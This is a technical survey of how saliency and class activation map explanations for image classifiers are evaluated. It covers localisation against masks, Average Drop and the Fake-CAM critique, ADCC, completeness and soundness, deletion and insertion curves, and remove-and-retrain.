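A classifier that relies on the object rarely relies on all of it, because one part may be enough to tell the classes apart. If a network recognises a bird species by its belly, and the belly is a quarter of the bird, a perfect map of the evidence has an IoU of 0.25. That map would get the maximum score on the pointing game and the energy share, but so would a map of the beak, which the network doesn't use.

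Training data affect how much of the object the network needs. Every picture in CUB contains a bird, so a network trained on it gains nothing from learning what birds in general look like. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is why maps on CUB cover only parts of the birds, and suggest adding pictures without birds to the training data.

They also prove a more general limit. Suppose a map gives each patch of a photograph the exact probability that the picture shows a duck, given that patch. A threshold can separate the duck perfectly only if every part of it is at least as good evidence for a duck as every part of the background. In an invented example, the values are 0.9 for the duck's head and body, 0.5 for water and 0.3 for its feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. If the duck fills 20 of 100 patches, five of them feet, and the rest is water,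 the best possible IoU is 15/20, or 0.75. Training on more pictures of water without ducks would lower the water's value, but this improves the score by changing the network.

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compares maps from nine methods against object masks, using the same ResNet-50 throughout. These are the average IoUs for five of the methods, including KernelSHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions.

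| Method | CUB birds | Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | USIS10K (underwater scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Occlusion scored far below Grad-CAM on the first two collections but well above it on the underwater scenes. The choice of score affected the rankings as much as the choice of images. On the underwater scenes, KernelSHAP had the lowest IoU of the nine methods but the second-highest localisation accuracy, 0.90. This accuracy measure appears to be a form of the pointing game.

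The paper's IoU of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on Pascal VOC is hard to reconcile with its statement that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on average. IoU can't exceed coverage, because the two have the same numerator and IoU's denominator is at least as large. The coverage figure is based on masks from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and may also use a different threshold. The paper describes the thresholding for its IoUs only as "suitable", so readers can't tell whether the masks or the threshold explains the gap.

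Somani and Prasad describe a low-scoring map that highlights only a bird's belly as faithful to the classifier's reasoning but inadequate as an outline of the bird. They don't test that faithfulness separately, so the classifier may have used the whole bird and the map may have failed to show it.

### Expert marks on medical images

In medicine, a map that misses the disease could mislead a doctor, so researchers often compare maps with marks drawn by experts. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia. The score was again the area under the precision-recall curve.

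The simplest baseline was an average of all the marks in the training and validation images. It is the same for every patient and shows only where the disease tends to be.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |

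Only XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, beat the average mark. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mark on collapsed lungs and did worse than it on pneumonia. Comparing the eight methods only with each other would have produced a clear ranking without showing that seven of them located disease no better than the average mark, which is a fixed picture.

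Arun and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with random ones, which erased what it had learned about X-rays. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, located pneumonia better with the random network than with the trained one. Grad-CAM did better with the trained network on both datasets. XRAI, the best localiser of the eight methods, produced similar maps with both networks. Its two maps of the same X-ray were more alike than its maps of two different X-rays typically are. XRAI was therefore partly highlighting structure in the X-ray that had little to do with what the network had learned.

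To set a human benchmark, Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays and a separate group of radiologists outline the same findings. The agreement between the two groups shows how well a person does on the task. The researchers tested seven methods, using ensembles of 30 networks, and the best combination was Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 architecture.

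On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. The IoU was 76% lower for lung lesions but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The higher score is probably due more to how hard it is to draw the edge of a consolidation than to Grad-CAM itself, since its hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding. The radiologists' highest average IoU was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so 1.0 is not a realistic target.

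The gap between the network's accuracy and the quality of its maps was widest for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network ranked them correctly 96.9% of the time, but its maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.7%. The network may have recognised the devices from something else in the picture, such as signs of a very ill patient. The low map scores could also be due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. It had 14 by 14 cells, and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide. A map that coarse can't trace a thin tube, however faithful it is. Across all ten findings, scores were lower for small, elongated and irregular shapes, as we would expect if the grid were too coarse.

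Three-dimensional scans make the task harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who didn't know which method had made each map judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The low hit rates in the November 2026 brain tumour study suggest that the problem persists in newer networks.

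The network needs checking as well as the map. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that maps for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, mostly highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks became less accurate and this agreement disappeared. The researchers suspect that the networks generalised poorly. If so, the loss of agreement may have correctly indicated that the networks were using the wrong evidence.

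### When the aim is to find the object

These objections apply to localisation scores used as evidence of faithfulness. If the map is meant to find the object, perhaps to give an annotator a draft outline, the marked position is the right reference, and it doesn't matter what the network relied on. The scores also take little computation, because they need one map per image and no further runs of the network on altered pictures. Anyone with the same maps, marks and threshold will get the same number.

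These scores are useful for comparing methods of locating objects. Choe and colleagues found that CAM located objects in OpenImages better than several methods based on pixel gradients, with an average precision of 60.5, compared with 57.5 for the best of those methods. CAM is a reasonable starting point for someone who has only class labels and needs to know roughly where objects are.

The marked images used to score a map can also be used to train a network to locate objects directly. With a ResNet-50, this direct training needed only one marked image per class to outperform CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three on ImageNet. Arun and colleagues likewise recommend a detection or segmentation model for locating disease.

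A segmentation model can also refine the map. Somani and Prasad combined several methods' maps and used the result to mark which points belonged to the object as input for SAM2. SAM2's outlines reached an average IoU of 78.4% on Pascal VOC, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on full outlines. Somani and Prasad credit much of this to SAM2's ability to correct and extend poor cues. This is a good result for finding objects, but the final outline is very weak evidence of what the classifier used.

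## Masking the image with the map

Localisation scores need images in which the object is marked, and they compare the map with the object rather than with the network's behaviour. A common alternative is to multiply the image by its heatmap, so that regions with low values fade and regions with high values stay visible, and then run the network on the masked image. The map scores well if the network's confidence in the class falls little or not at all.

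Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced the two standard scores along with Grad-CAM++. With `y` for the confidence on the full image and `o` for the confidence on the masked image, they are:

```
Average Drop     = 100 × average over images of max(0, y − o) / y
Average Increase = 100 × share of images where o > y
```

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a rise counts as a drop of zero. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase.

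Average Drop and Average Increase can disagree. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both. On Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop, 19.53% against 28.54%, but Grad-CAM had the higher Average Increase, 21.43% against 18.96%. The Grad-CAM++ paper still counts Pascal VOC as a win for Grad-CAM++.

### What a low drop shows

The masked image is a new picture made from both the photograph and the map. A small drop in confidence shows that this picture is sufficient, meaning that the network is about as confident in the class as before. It doesn't show that the network relied on the same region in the full photograph.

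*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a photograph of several swans in which Grad-CAM mainly highlights the two most visible ones. Those two may well be sufficient for the network to recognise a swan. But if they were removed, the network might still recognise a swan from one that is only partly in view, so that swan may be sufficient too. The whole photograph is always sufficient. Sufficiency is therefore informative only if the region left visible is small. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the goal as finding the smallest sufficient region, but Average Drop has no term for the region's size.

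Average Increase uses confidence instead of the logit, so an image can count towards it even when masking lowers the class's own logit. Suppose a network has two classes, with logits of 2 and 1, so its confidence in the first is 73%. If masking lowers the logits to 1 and −2, that confidence rises to 95% because the second logit fell further.

A high drop is ambiguous as well. The masked image is out-of-distribution, and the network may simply handle such pictures badly.

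### One name for several tests

Papers print Average Drop with different denominators. Chattopadhyay and colleagues divide by the confidence on the full image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) prints the confidence on the masked image instead. With that formula, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 100% instead of 50%, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is 700% instead of 87.5%. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who implements the printed formula will get scores that they can't compare with those in other papers. Several papers, including the original one, also leave out the division by the number of images.

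Papers also differ in how they mask the image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply it by the unaltered map, while Wang and colleagues also mute half of the pixels. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, keeps every pixel with a positive map value at full brightness and hides the rest. Under that rule, a map with a tiny positive value everywhere reveals the whole photograph. *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, uses the name "average drop" for the reverse test, which hides the top 20% of pixels, so a high drop is good.

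Such choices make it hard to compare numbers between papers. For example, *IS-CAM* (2020), which introduces a variant of Score-CAM, and Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, both report Average Drop for Score-CAM on VGG-16, with very different results. These are the published values for VGG-16 on ImageNet validation images:

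| Source | Number of images | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| IS-CAM | 2,000 | – | 48.22% |
| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 66.42% | 26.13% |
| Cai | 50,000 | 22.67% | – |

Grad-CAM's two scores on the full 50,000 images differ by 44 points, more than the 40 points by which Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM in Poppi and colleagues' own comparison. Part of the difference may come from the maps, since Cai computed his from the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the confidence.

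### Fake-CAM

Poppi and colleagues showed that a trivial map can score well on Average Drop and Average Increase. Their map, Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0, so the masked image is the original photograph without one corner pixel. They compared Fake-CAM's scores with those of real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using six networks.

| Network | Average Drop, Fake-CAM | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Average Increase, Fake-CAM | Average Increase, Score-CAM |
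|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15% | 26.13% | 45.51% | 24.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 12.81% | 45.37% | 40.41% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38% | 8.61% | 47.54% | 46.00% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36% | 7.20% | 43.98% | 47.93% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34% | 7.20% | 46.70% | 45.70% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26% | 5.37% | 42.43% | 47.70% |

Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods on every network, and Fake-CAM easily beat it each time. In the paper's table, Fake-CAM also won on Average Increase for four of the six networks and lost to Score-CAM on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, although the paper states that it won on all six.

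Fake-CAM's Average Increase is close to 50% because removing a corner pixel raises or lowers the confidence very slightly, more or less at random, and the score counts every rise, however small. Score-CAM's 46.00% on ResNet-50 is more impressive than Fake-CAM's 47.54% because Score-CAM hid much more of the picture, but Average Increase doesn't measure how much is hidden. *JAFAR* also reports Average Gain, which measures how much the confidence improves, so Fake-CAM should score close to zero on it.

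### Adding coherency and complexity

To penalise maps like Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other scores.

Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method explains the masked image instead of the original. It is the correlation `r` between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as `(r + 1) / 2`.

Complexity measures how much the map highlights. The paper defines it as the sum of the map's values, but its results, which reach exactly 100% for Fake-CAM, only make sense if complexity is the average of those values.

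The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of coherency and the complements of the other two, with all three as fractions:

`ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop))`

For Score-CAM on ResNet-50, coherency is 0.981, complexity is 0.421 and the drop is 0.086, so ADCC is 3 / (1.02 + 1.73 + 1.09) = 0.78. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of its parts is zero. One of those parts is 1 − complexity, and Fake-CAM has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is practically zero on every network.

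The formula gives the three parts equal weight, and this choice can decide the ranking. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 28.06%, about four times Score-CAM's 7.20%. Grad-CAM still had the higher ADCC, 76.09% to 75.38%, because its complexity was only 25.57%, compared with 46.86% for Score-CAM. The paper doesn't explain why this reduction in highlighting should make up for the greater loss of confidence.

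ADCC is also easy to misread, because a poor map can score well above zero. Cai's tests include a control that gives each activation map a random weight. On ResNet-50, this control had a coherency of 54.29%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09. Its ADCC was 48.77%, while the real methods scored between 76% and 79%. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture would have perfect coherency, because it never changes.

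### Why ADCC can still be fooled

Complexity is an average, so a map can lower it by dimming the whole picture, without selecting any region. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a map, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1.

HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1. Its complexity is 0.5. The masked image is the whole photograph at half strength, which a network can often still recognise. If the drop is 0.1, then

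`ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73`

In Poppi and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.73 on ResNeXt-50 and 0.74 on ResNet-18. A darker map, with a value of 0.3, could score even higher. Its complexity would fall to 0.3, and if the drop were 0.2, its ADCC would be 0.82, equal to the best score in that table.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks and found that its Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods. They therefore propose a different composite score, ARCC.

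Another precaution is to keep a fixed number of pixels at full brightness and hide the rest. HalfCAM gets no advantage from this, because nearly all its values are tied and so don't determine which pixels to keep. The number of pixels kept still matters, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages its sufficiency score over several such numbers.

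### Methods that use the test to make the map

Score-CAM gets its weights by masking the image with each activation map, and Average Drop masks the image with the final heatmap. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Score-CAM, describe the two ideas as similar. They report an Average Drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM, and some of that lead may come from the similarity.

Score-CAM at least weights its channels one by one, without checking how the combined map performs. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) optimise the combined map directly in *Opti-CAM*. For each image, their method searches for the weights that maximise the class's logit on the masked image. They report that it does much better than other CAM methods on the classification metrics they consider most relevant. Since the search uses the same image and network as the test, that result mainly shows that the search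 worked.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues go further by letting the user choose the metric. Their program, SyCAM, searches for a weighting formula that scores well on it. When they chose an insertion test on which Score-CAM was the best existing method, SyCAM produced a formula that closely resembled Score-CAM. When they chose overlap with marked regions on COVID-19 X-rays, SyCAM's maps matched those regions better than the other methods' maps did. Such a program is designed to produce high scores on the chosen metric, so those scores aren't independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

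This objection has a good reply. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone would use an indirect method if the metric really defines a good explanation. If someone wants to know which small region is enough for the network, they should search for that region directly, and Opti-CAM's use of masking to do so is not suspicious.

The search could exploit quirks of the metric or the network. Zhou and Shah tested this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for the word rankings that did best on a combined score of how far the model's output moved when they removed the top words and how close it stayed to the original when they kept only those words. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method in the test, and 0.006 for random rankings. The search also did well on average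 on other metrics, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it was exploiting the model.

That is encouraging, but the reviews averaged 19 words, while a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. An image has far more possible masks, so a search can more easily find a strange one that happens to work. Opti-CAM has less freedom than a method that sets every pixel separately, because it can only mix existing activation maps.

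Zhou and Shah also point out that, conversely, someone can invent a metric on which any given method scores best, such as closeness to that method's own maps. The best score on a metric therefore proves little without a separate reason to care about that metric. An evaluator who compares Score-CAM or Opti-CAM with Grad-CAM should include tests that don't resemble the way either method sets its weights.

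The network can distort these scores too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), also about text models, describes an algorithm that raises sufficiency scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing the original predictions or explanations. Something similar could happen by accident with images. A network trained on many partly blacked-out pictures would probably have a lower Average Drop for the same maps.

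### Completeness and soundness

A mask can also add information through the shape of the area it hides. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) give an example in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. A network was at least 99% sure that a small photograph showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. The researchers then searched for a mask that would favour "frog". As they revealed more and more of the photograph in the order given by that mask, the network's confidence in "frog" averaged about 0.71, even though every visible pixel came from the bird photograph.

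If a method can produce a convincing mask for "frog" in this image, its mask for "bird" is weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat a map as a proof that the network detects a certain label in the image, and borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system should be able to prove true statements (completeness) but not false ones (soundness).

Let `f` be the network's confidence in a label on the full image. Let `g` be its average confidence when only the map's top pixels are visible and the rest are grey, taken over every possible number of pixels. Apart from small floors for tiny values, the scores are:

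```
completeness = min(g / f, 1)
soundness    = min(f / g, 1)
```

Each image's score is that of its worst label, and the final score is the average over all images. Average Drop depends only on whether the equivalent of `g` is high for one label. For this score, `g` should also stay low wherever `f` is low.

In one photograph, the network gave "desk" 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A rough mask did very well for "desk", with a `g` of 0.70, but the same method's mask for "desktop computer" had a `g` of 0.29, more than twice the network's confidence on the original photograph. Its soundness was 0.44. A smoother mask raised soundness to 0.89, with slightly lower completeness, 0.97 instead of 1.

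The researchers then compared their own method, which learns a separate mask for each label, with five earlier methods and two control maps. None of the methods was a class activation map. The comparison used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes.

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, smooth and enlarged from a coarse grid | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Learned mask, smooth but at full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 |
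| Best of the five earlier methods | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Central blob | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random values | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The blob scored higher on completeness than four of the five earlier methods. Random values scored higher on soundness than the full-resolution mask, so a soundness score is of little use without a completeness score.

The first two rows are encouraging for class activation maps. Learning the mask on a coarse grid and enlarging it greatly improved soundness and barely reduced completeness. Class activation maps are also coarse and enlarged by design, so they are probably less prone to misleading patterns than a mask whose pixels can each be set freely, though this would be worth measuring.

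A method can score well on soundness simply by returning the same map for every label. The best earlier method did this, and when Gupta and colleagues tried it with their own method, soundness rose and completeness didn't fall. Class-agnostic methods such as Eigen-CAM would benefit in the same way. As a check, Gupta and colleagues also report completeness for only the labels that the network did not choose, and returning the same map for every label scores poorly on that measure.

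Soundness can give a correct map a low score when a photograph shows several objects. In Wang and colleagues' picture of a dog and a cat, Score-CAM highlighted the cat even though the model's confidence in that class was only 0.2%. Suppose that showing only the cat raised the confidence to an average of 40%. Soundness would then be only 0.002 / 0.4 = 0.005, even though the map highlighted the right animal. The original confidence was low because the dog was in the picture, and the mask removed the dog. Gupta and colleagues limit their definitions to images with a single label, and evaluators who use soundness should test it on such images.

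## Removing pixels in order of importance

Average Drop masks the image once, while deletion and insertion change it in small steps and record the network's confidence in the class after each one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both tests, along with an attribution method of the same name. The method runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's confidence in the class for that copy.

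Deletion works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by their values in the map, highest first.
2. Record the network's confidence on the full image.
3. Overwrite the top few per cent of pixels with a replacement value, such as grey, and record the confidence again.
4. Repeat until none of the original pixels are left.
5. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

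If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the confidence falls early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, again from the highest value down, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions: a dog's head, its body, some grass and the sky. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B ranks the grass first, then the head, the body and the sky. These are invented confidences in "dog":

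| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the area under the curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the curve's heights at the strip's two ends. For map A's deletion curve, the area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.275 + 0.10 + 0.025) ≈ 0.26. Map A does better on both tests.

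Restoring the most important pixels first produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as deleting the least important pixels first, provided both use the same replacement value. Many papers report the deletion version and abbreviate the two deletion orders as MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first).

The details of this method also vary between papers. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide each curve by its highest value before computing the area, which would change map A's 0.26 to 0.29. They also remove one cell of the coarse map at each step, so a grid of 14 by 14 cells takes 196 steps.

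### Only the order counts

Both tests use the map's values only for sorting. Suppose map A gives the four regions the values 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and map C gives them 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The two maps produce the same deletion order and therefore the same deletion score, 0.26, although map C would colour three quarters of the picture as important.

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a Score-CAM map of a bird. They multiplied its values by a constant and applied a softmax, which concentrates the map around its peak but keeps the pixels in the same order. The resulting maps look very different but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

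One advantage over overlap is that rescaling a map can't change its score. Applying ReLU can change the score, because it creates ties. In the small network from the first section, the top right cell contributed 0 to the sum and the bottom left cell −4, but both are 0 in the heatmap, so which is removed first depends on the sorting routine. A routine that leaves ties in their original order would remove the zero pixels starting from the top left corner of the picture.

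### Deletion and insertion favour different maps

Gomez and colleagues scored several methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds from the CUB dataset. Ablation-CAM, which appears in the table, weights each activation map by how much the class score falls when that map is switched off. The table's last two columns are explained below.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
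|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 |

Grad-CAM++ scores best on deletion and Score-CAM on insertion, so a paper that reported only one test could make either method look best by its choice of test. Score-CAM may have an advantage on insertion because the test resembles the way Score-CAM sets its weights.

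The sharpness of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that maps that pick out a small decisive region do better on deletion, because the model's confidence falls as soon as that region is removed. More spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring back useful secondary details early. Using a finer grid for the paper's own maps improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

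### Correlation scores

To make the map's values count, Gomez and colleagues propose deletion correlation and insertion correlation. If `s_k` is the map's value for the region removed at step `k`, and `c_k` is the confidence after that step, then

`deletion correlation = correlation between s_k and (c_{k−1} − c_k)`

In the example, the confidence falls by 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Map A's values are twice these falls, so its correlation is 1. Map C has the same deletion area as Map A but a correlation of 0.71. Insertion correlation instead compares a map's values with the rises in confidence as the regions are restored.

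Adding a constant to every value of a map leaves the correlation unchanged, so a map that overstates every pixel's importance by the same amount can still score 1. Redundant evidence causes a more serious problem. If a picture shows two swans and either is enough for the network, deleting one barely changes the output, but then deleting the other changes it a lot. A map that correctly gives both swans the same value therefore gets a low correlation.

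The deletion correlations in the table are modest, and the insertion correlations are close to zero. Gomez and colleagues conclude that, during insertion, the maps' values reflect the effect on the class score about as well as random values would. The shape of the curves could be partly responsible. If the confidence jumps at one or two steps and hardly moves at the others, no smooth map can correlate well with it.

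### Missing evidence or a strange image

A deletion curve can't show whether confidence fell because the removed pixels held evidence for the class or because the picture became so unlike the training images that the network handled it badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a network can lose because pictures with pixels removed are unlike those it was trained on. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

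Gomez and colleagues studied how deletion affects a network's internal representations by plotting those of 100 partly masked bird photographs in two dimensions. They used UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. With 40% of the image masked, the representations already lay far from those of 500 ordinary test images. More than half of the steps in a full deletion run use images with at least that much masked. UMAP distorts distances, so the plot can't show exactly how far the representations had moved.

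Blurred images also moved away from the ordinary ones, though less far. Petsiuk and colleagues had expected this and used a blurred starting image for insertion, because on a plain canvas the network might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, and choosing a replacement value for that purpose makes the confound worse.

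The pattern of the removed pixels also affects the model's output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the drop in output to the removal of isolated pixels, regardless of the information they held. This fits the result in *endoExplain*, where deleting scattered random pixels lowered the logit more than deleting the top pixels of any map.

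### Black patches in a breast MRI classifier

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the replacement value can affect the comparison with a random order. It tested maps on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses an attention step to share information between them. This let the researchers remove a patch completely by making the attention step skip it. They compared this with painting the patch black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values they used were far outside the range of values in the test scans.

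The table gives deletion areas, averaged over the three classes. Gradient Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that combines attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Removed in the attention step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
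| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.008, well within the uncertainty, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When the researchers instead removed the patches in the attention step, Grad-CAM's lead grew to 0.176. Its own area hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came from the random order, which did far less damage when patches were removed this way than when they were blacked out.

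The areas in the black column are all close to 0.333. A network that gave the same answer to every image would average exactly this value, because the confidences in the three classes add up to 1. The match suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to make the network's answers nearly constant, after which the order of removal can't matter much.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on the replacement. The comparison with random removal clearly supports this. The changes at the top of the ranking are weaker evidence, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were never more than 0.010 apart. Small gaps deserve some caution because the paper gives areas of both 0.412 and 0.445 for GMAR, another transformer method, in the same setting. The study covers only one task, on which the network's accuracy was 57%.

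A convolutional network has no attention step that could skip a patch. Its filters need a number at every position, so an evaluator has to replace the removed pixels with other values. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, note that neural networks in general can't fully ignore an input. The method in the last column of the table is therefore not available for most class activation maps, but the problem in the first column still applies, and a map can look no better than chance because of the colour of the patches.

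### How much of the lead comes from knowing the class

Some of the methods in the MRI study make a map for a chosen class, while others, such as plain attention maps, are class-agnostic. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. These are the deletion areas with patches removed in the attention step:

| Map | For one class | Averaged over classes |
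|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention in the last layer | – | 0.407 |
| Random | – | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM led the plain attention map by 0.071 before averaging and trailed it by 0.068 afterwards. The researchers infer that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from having information about the class rather than from how they build the map.

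For the averaged maps, the researchers also replaced ReLU with absolute gradients, so evidence for and against a class counted equally. This change alone may have worsened Grad-CAM's result, and HiResCAM's area barely changed. The original lead is also fair if the purpose is to explain a particular class. But the result matters when comparing Grad-CAM with a class-agnostic method such as Eigen-CAM, since Grad-CAM may do better on a deletion test only because it was given the class whose confidence the test records.

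### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of strange images by training new networks on them, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An evaluator makes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top 10% of each image's pixels with the mean colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Lower accuracy means a better score for the maps.

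The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. They tested no class activation maps, but some popular methods based on pixel gradients did poorly. Removing the pixels chosen by these methods lowered accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining it lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did.

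Unlike a deletion test, which tests the network that made the prediction, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose a network recognises polyps by the dye around them, and a faithful map highlights the dye. After the evaluator removes the dye from all the images, a new network can learn to recognise the polyps themselves. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad ROAR score.

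Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network differs from the original and that redundant evidence can hide a map's quality. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data in which each point had 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with ROAR it held up until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone. They take this as evidence that ROAR is right and the test without retraining is wrong.

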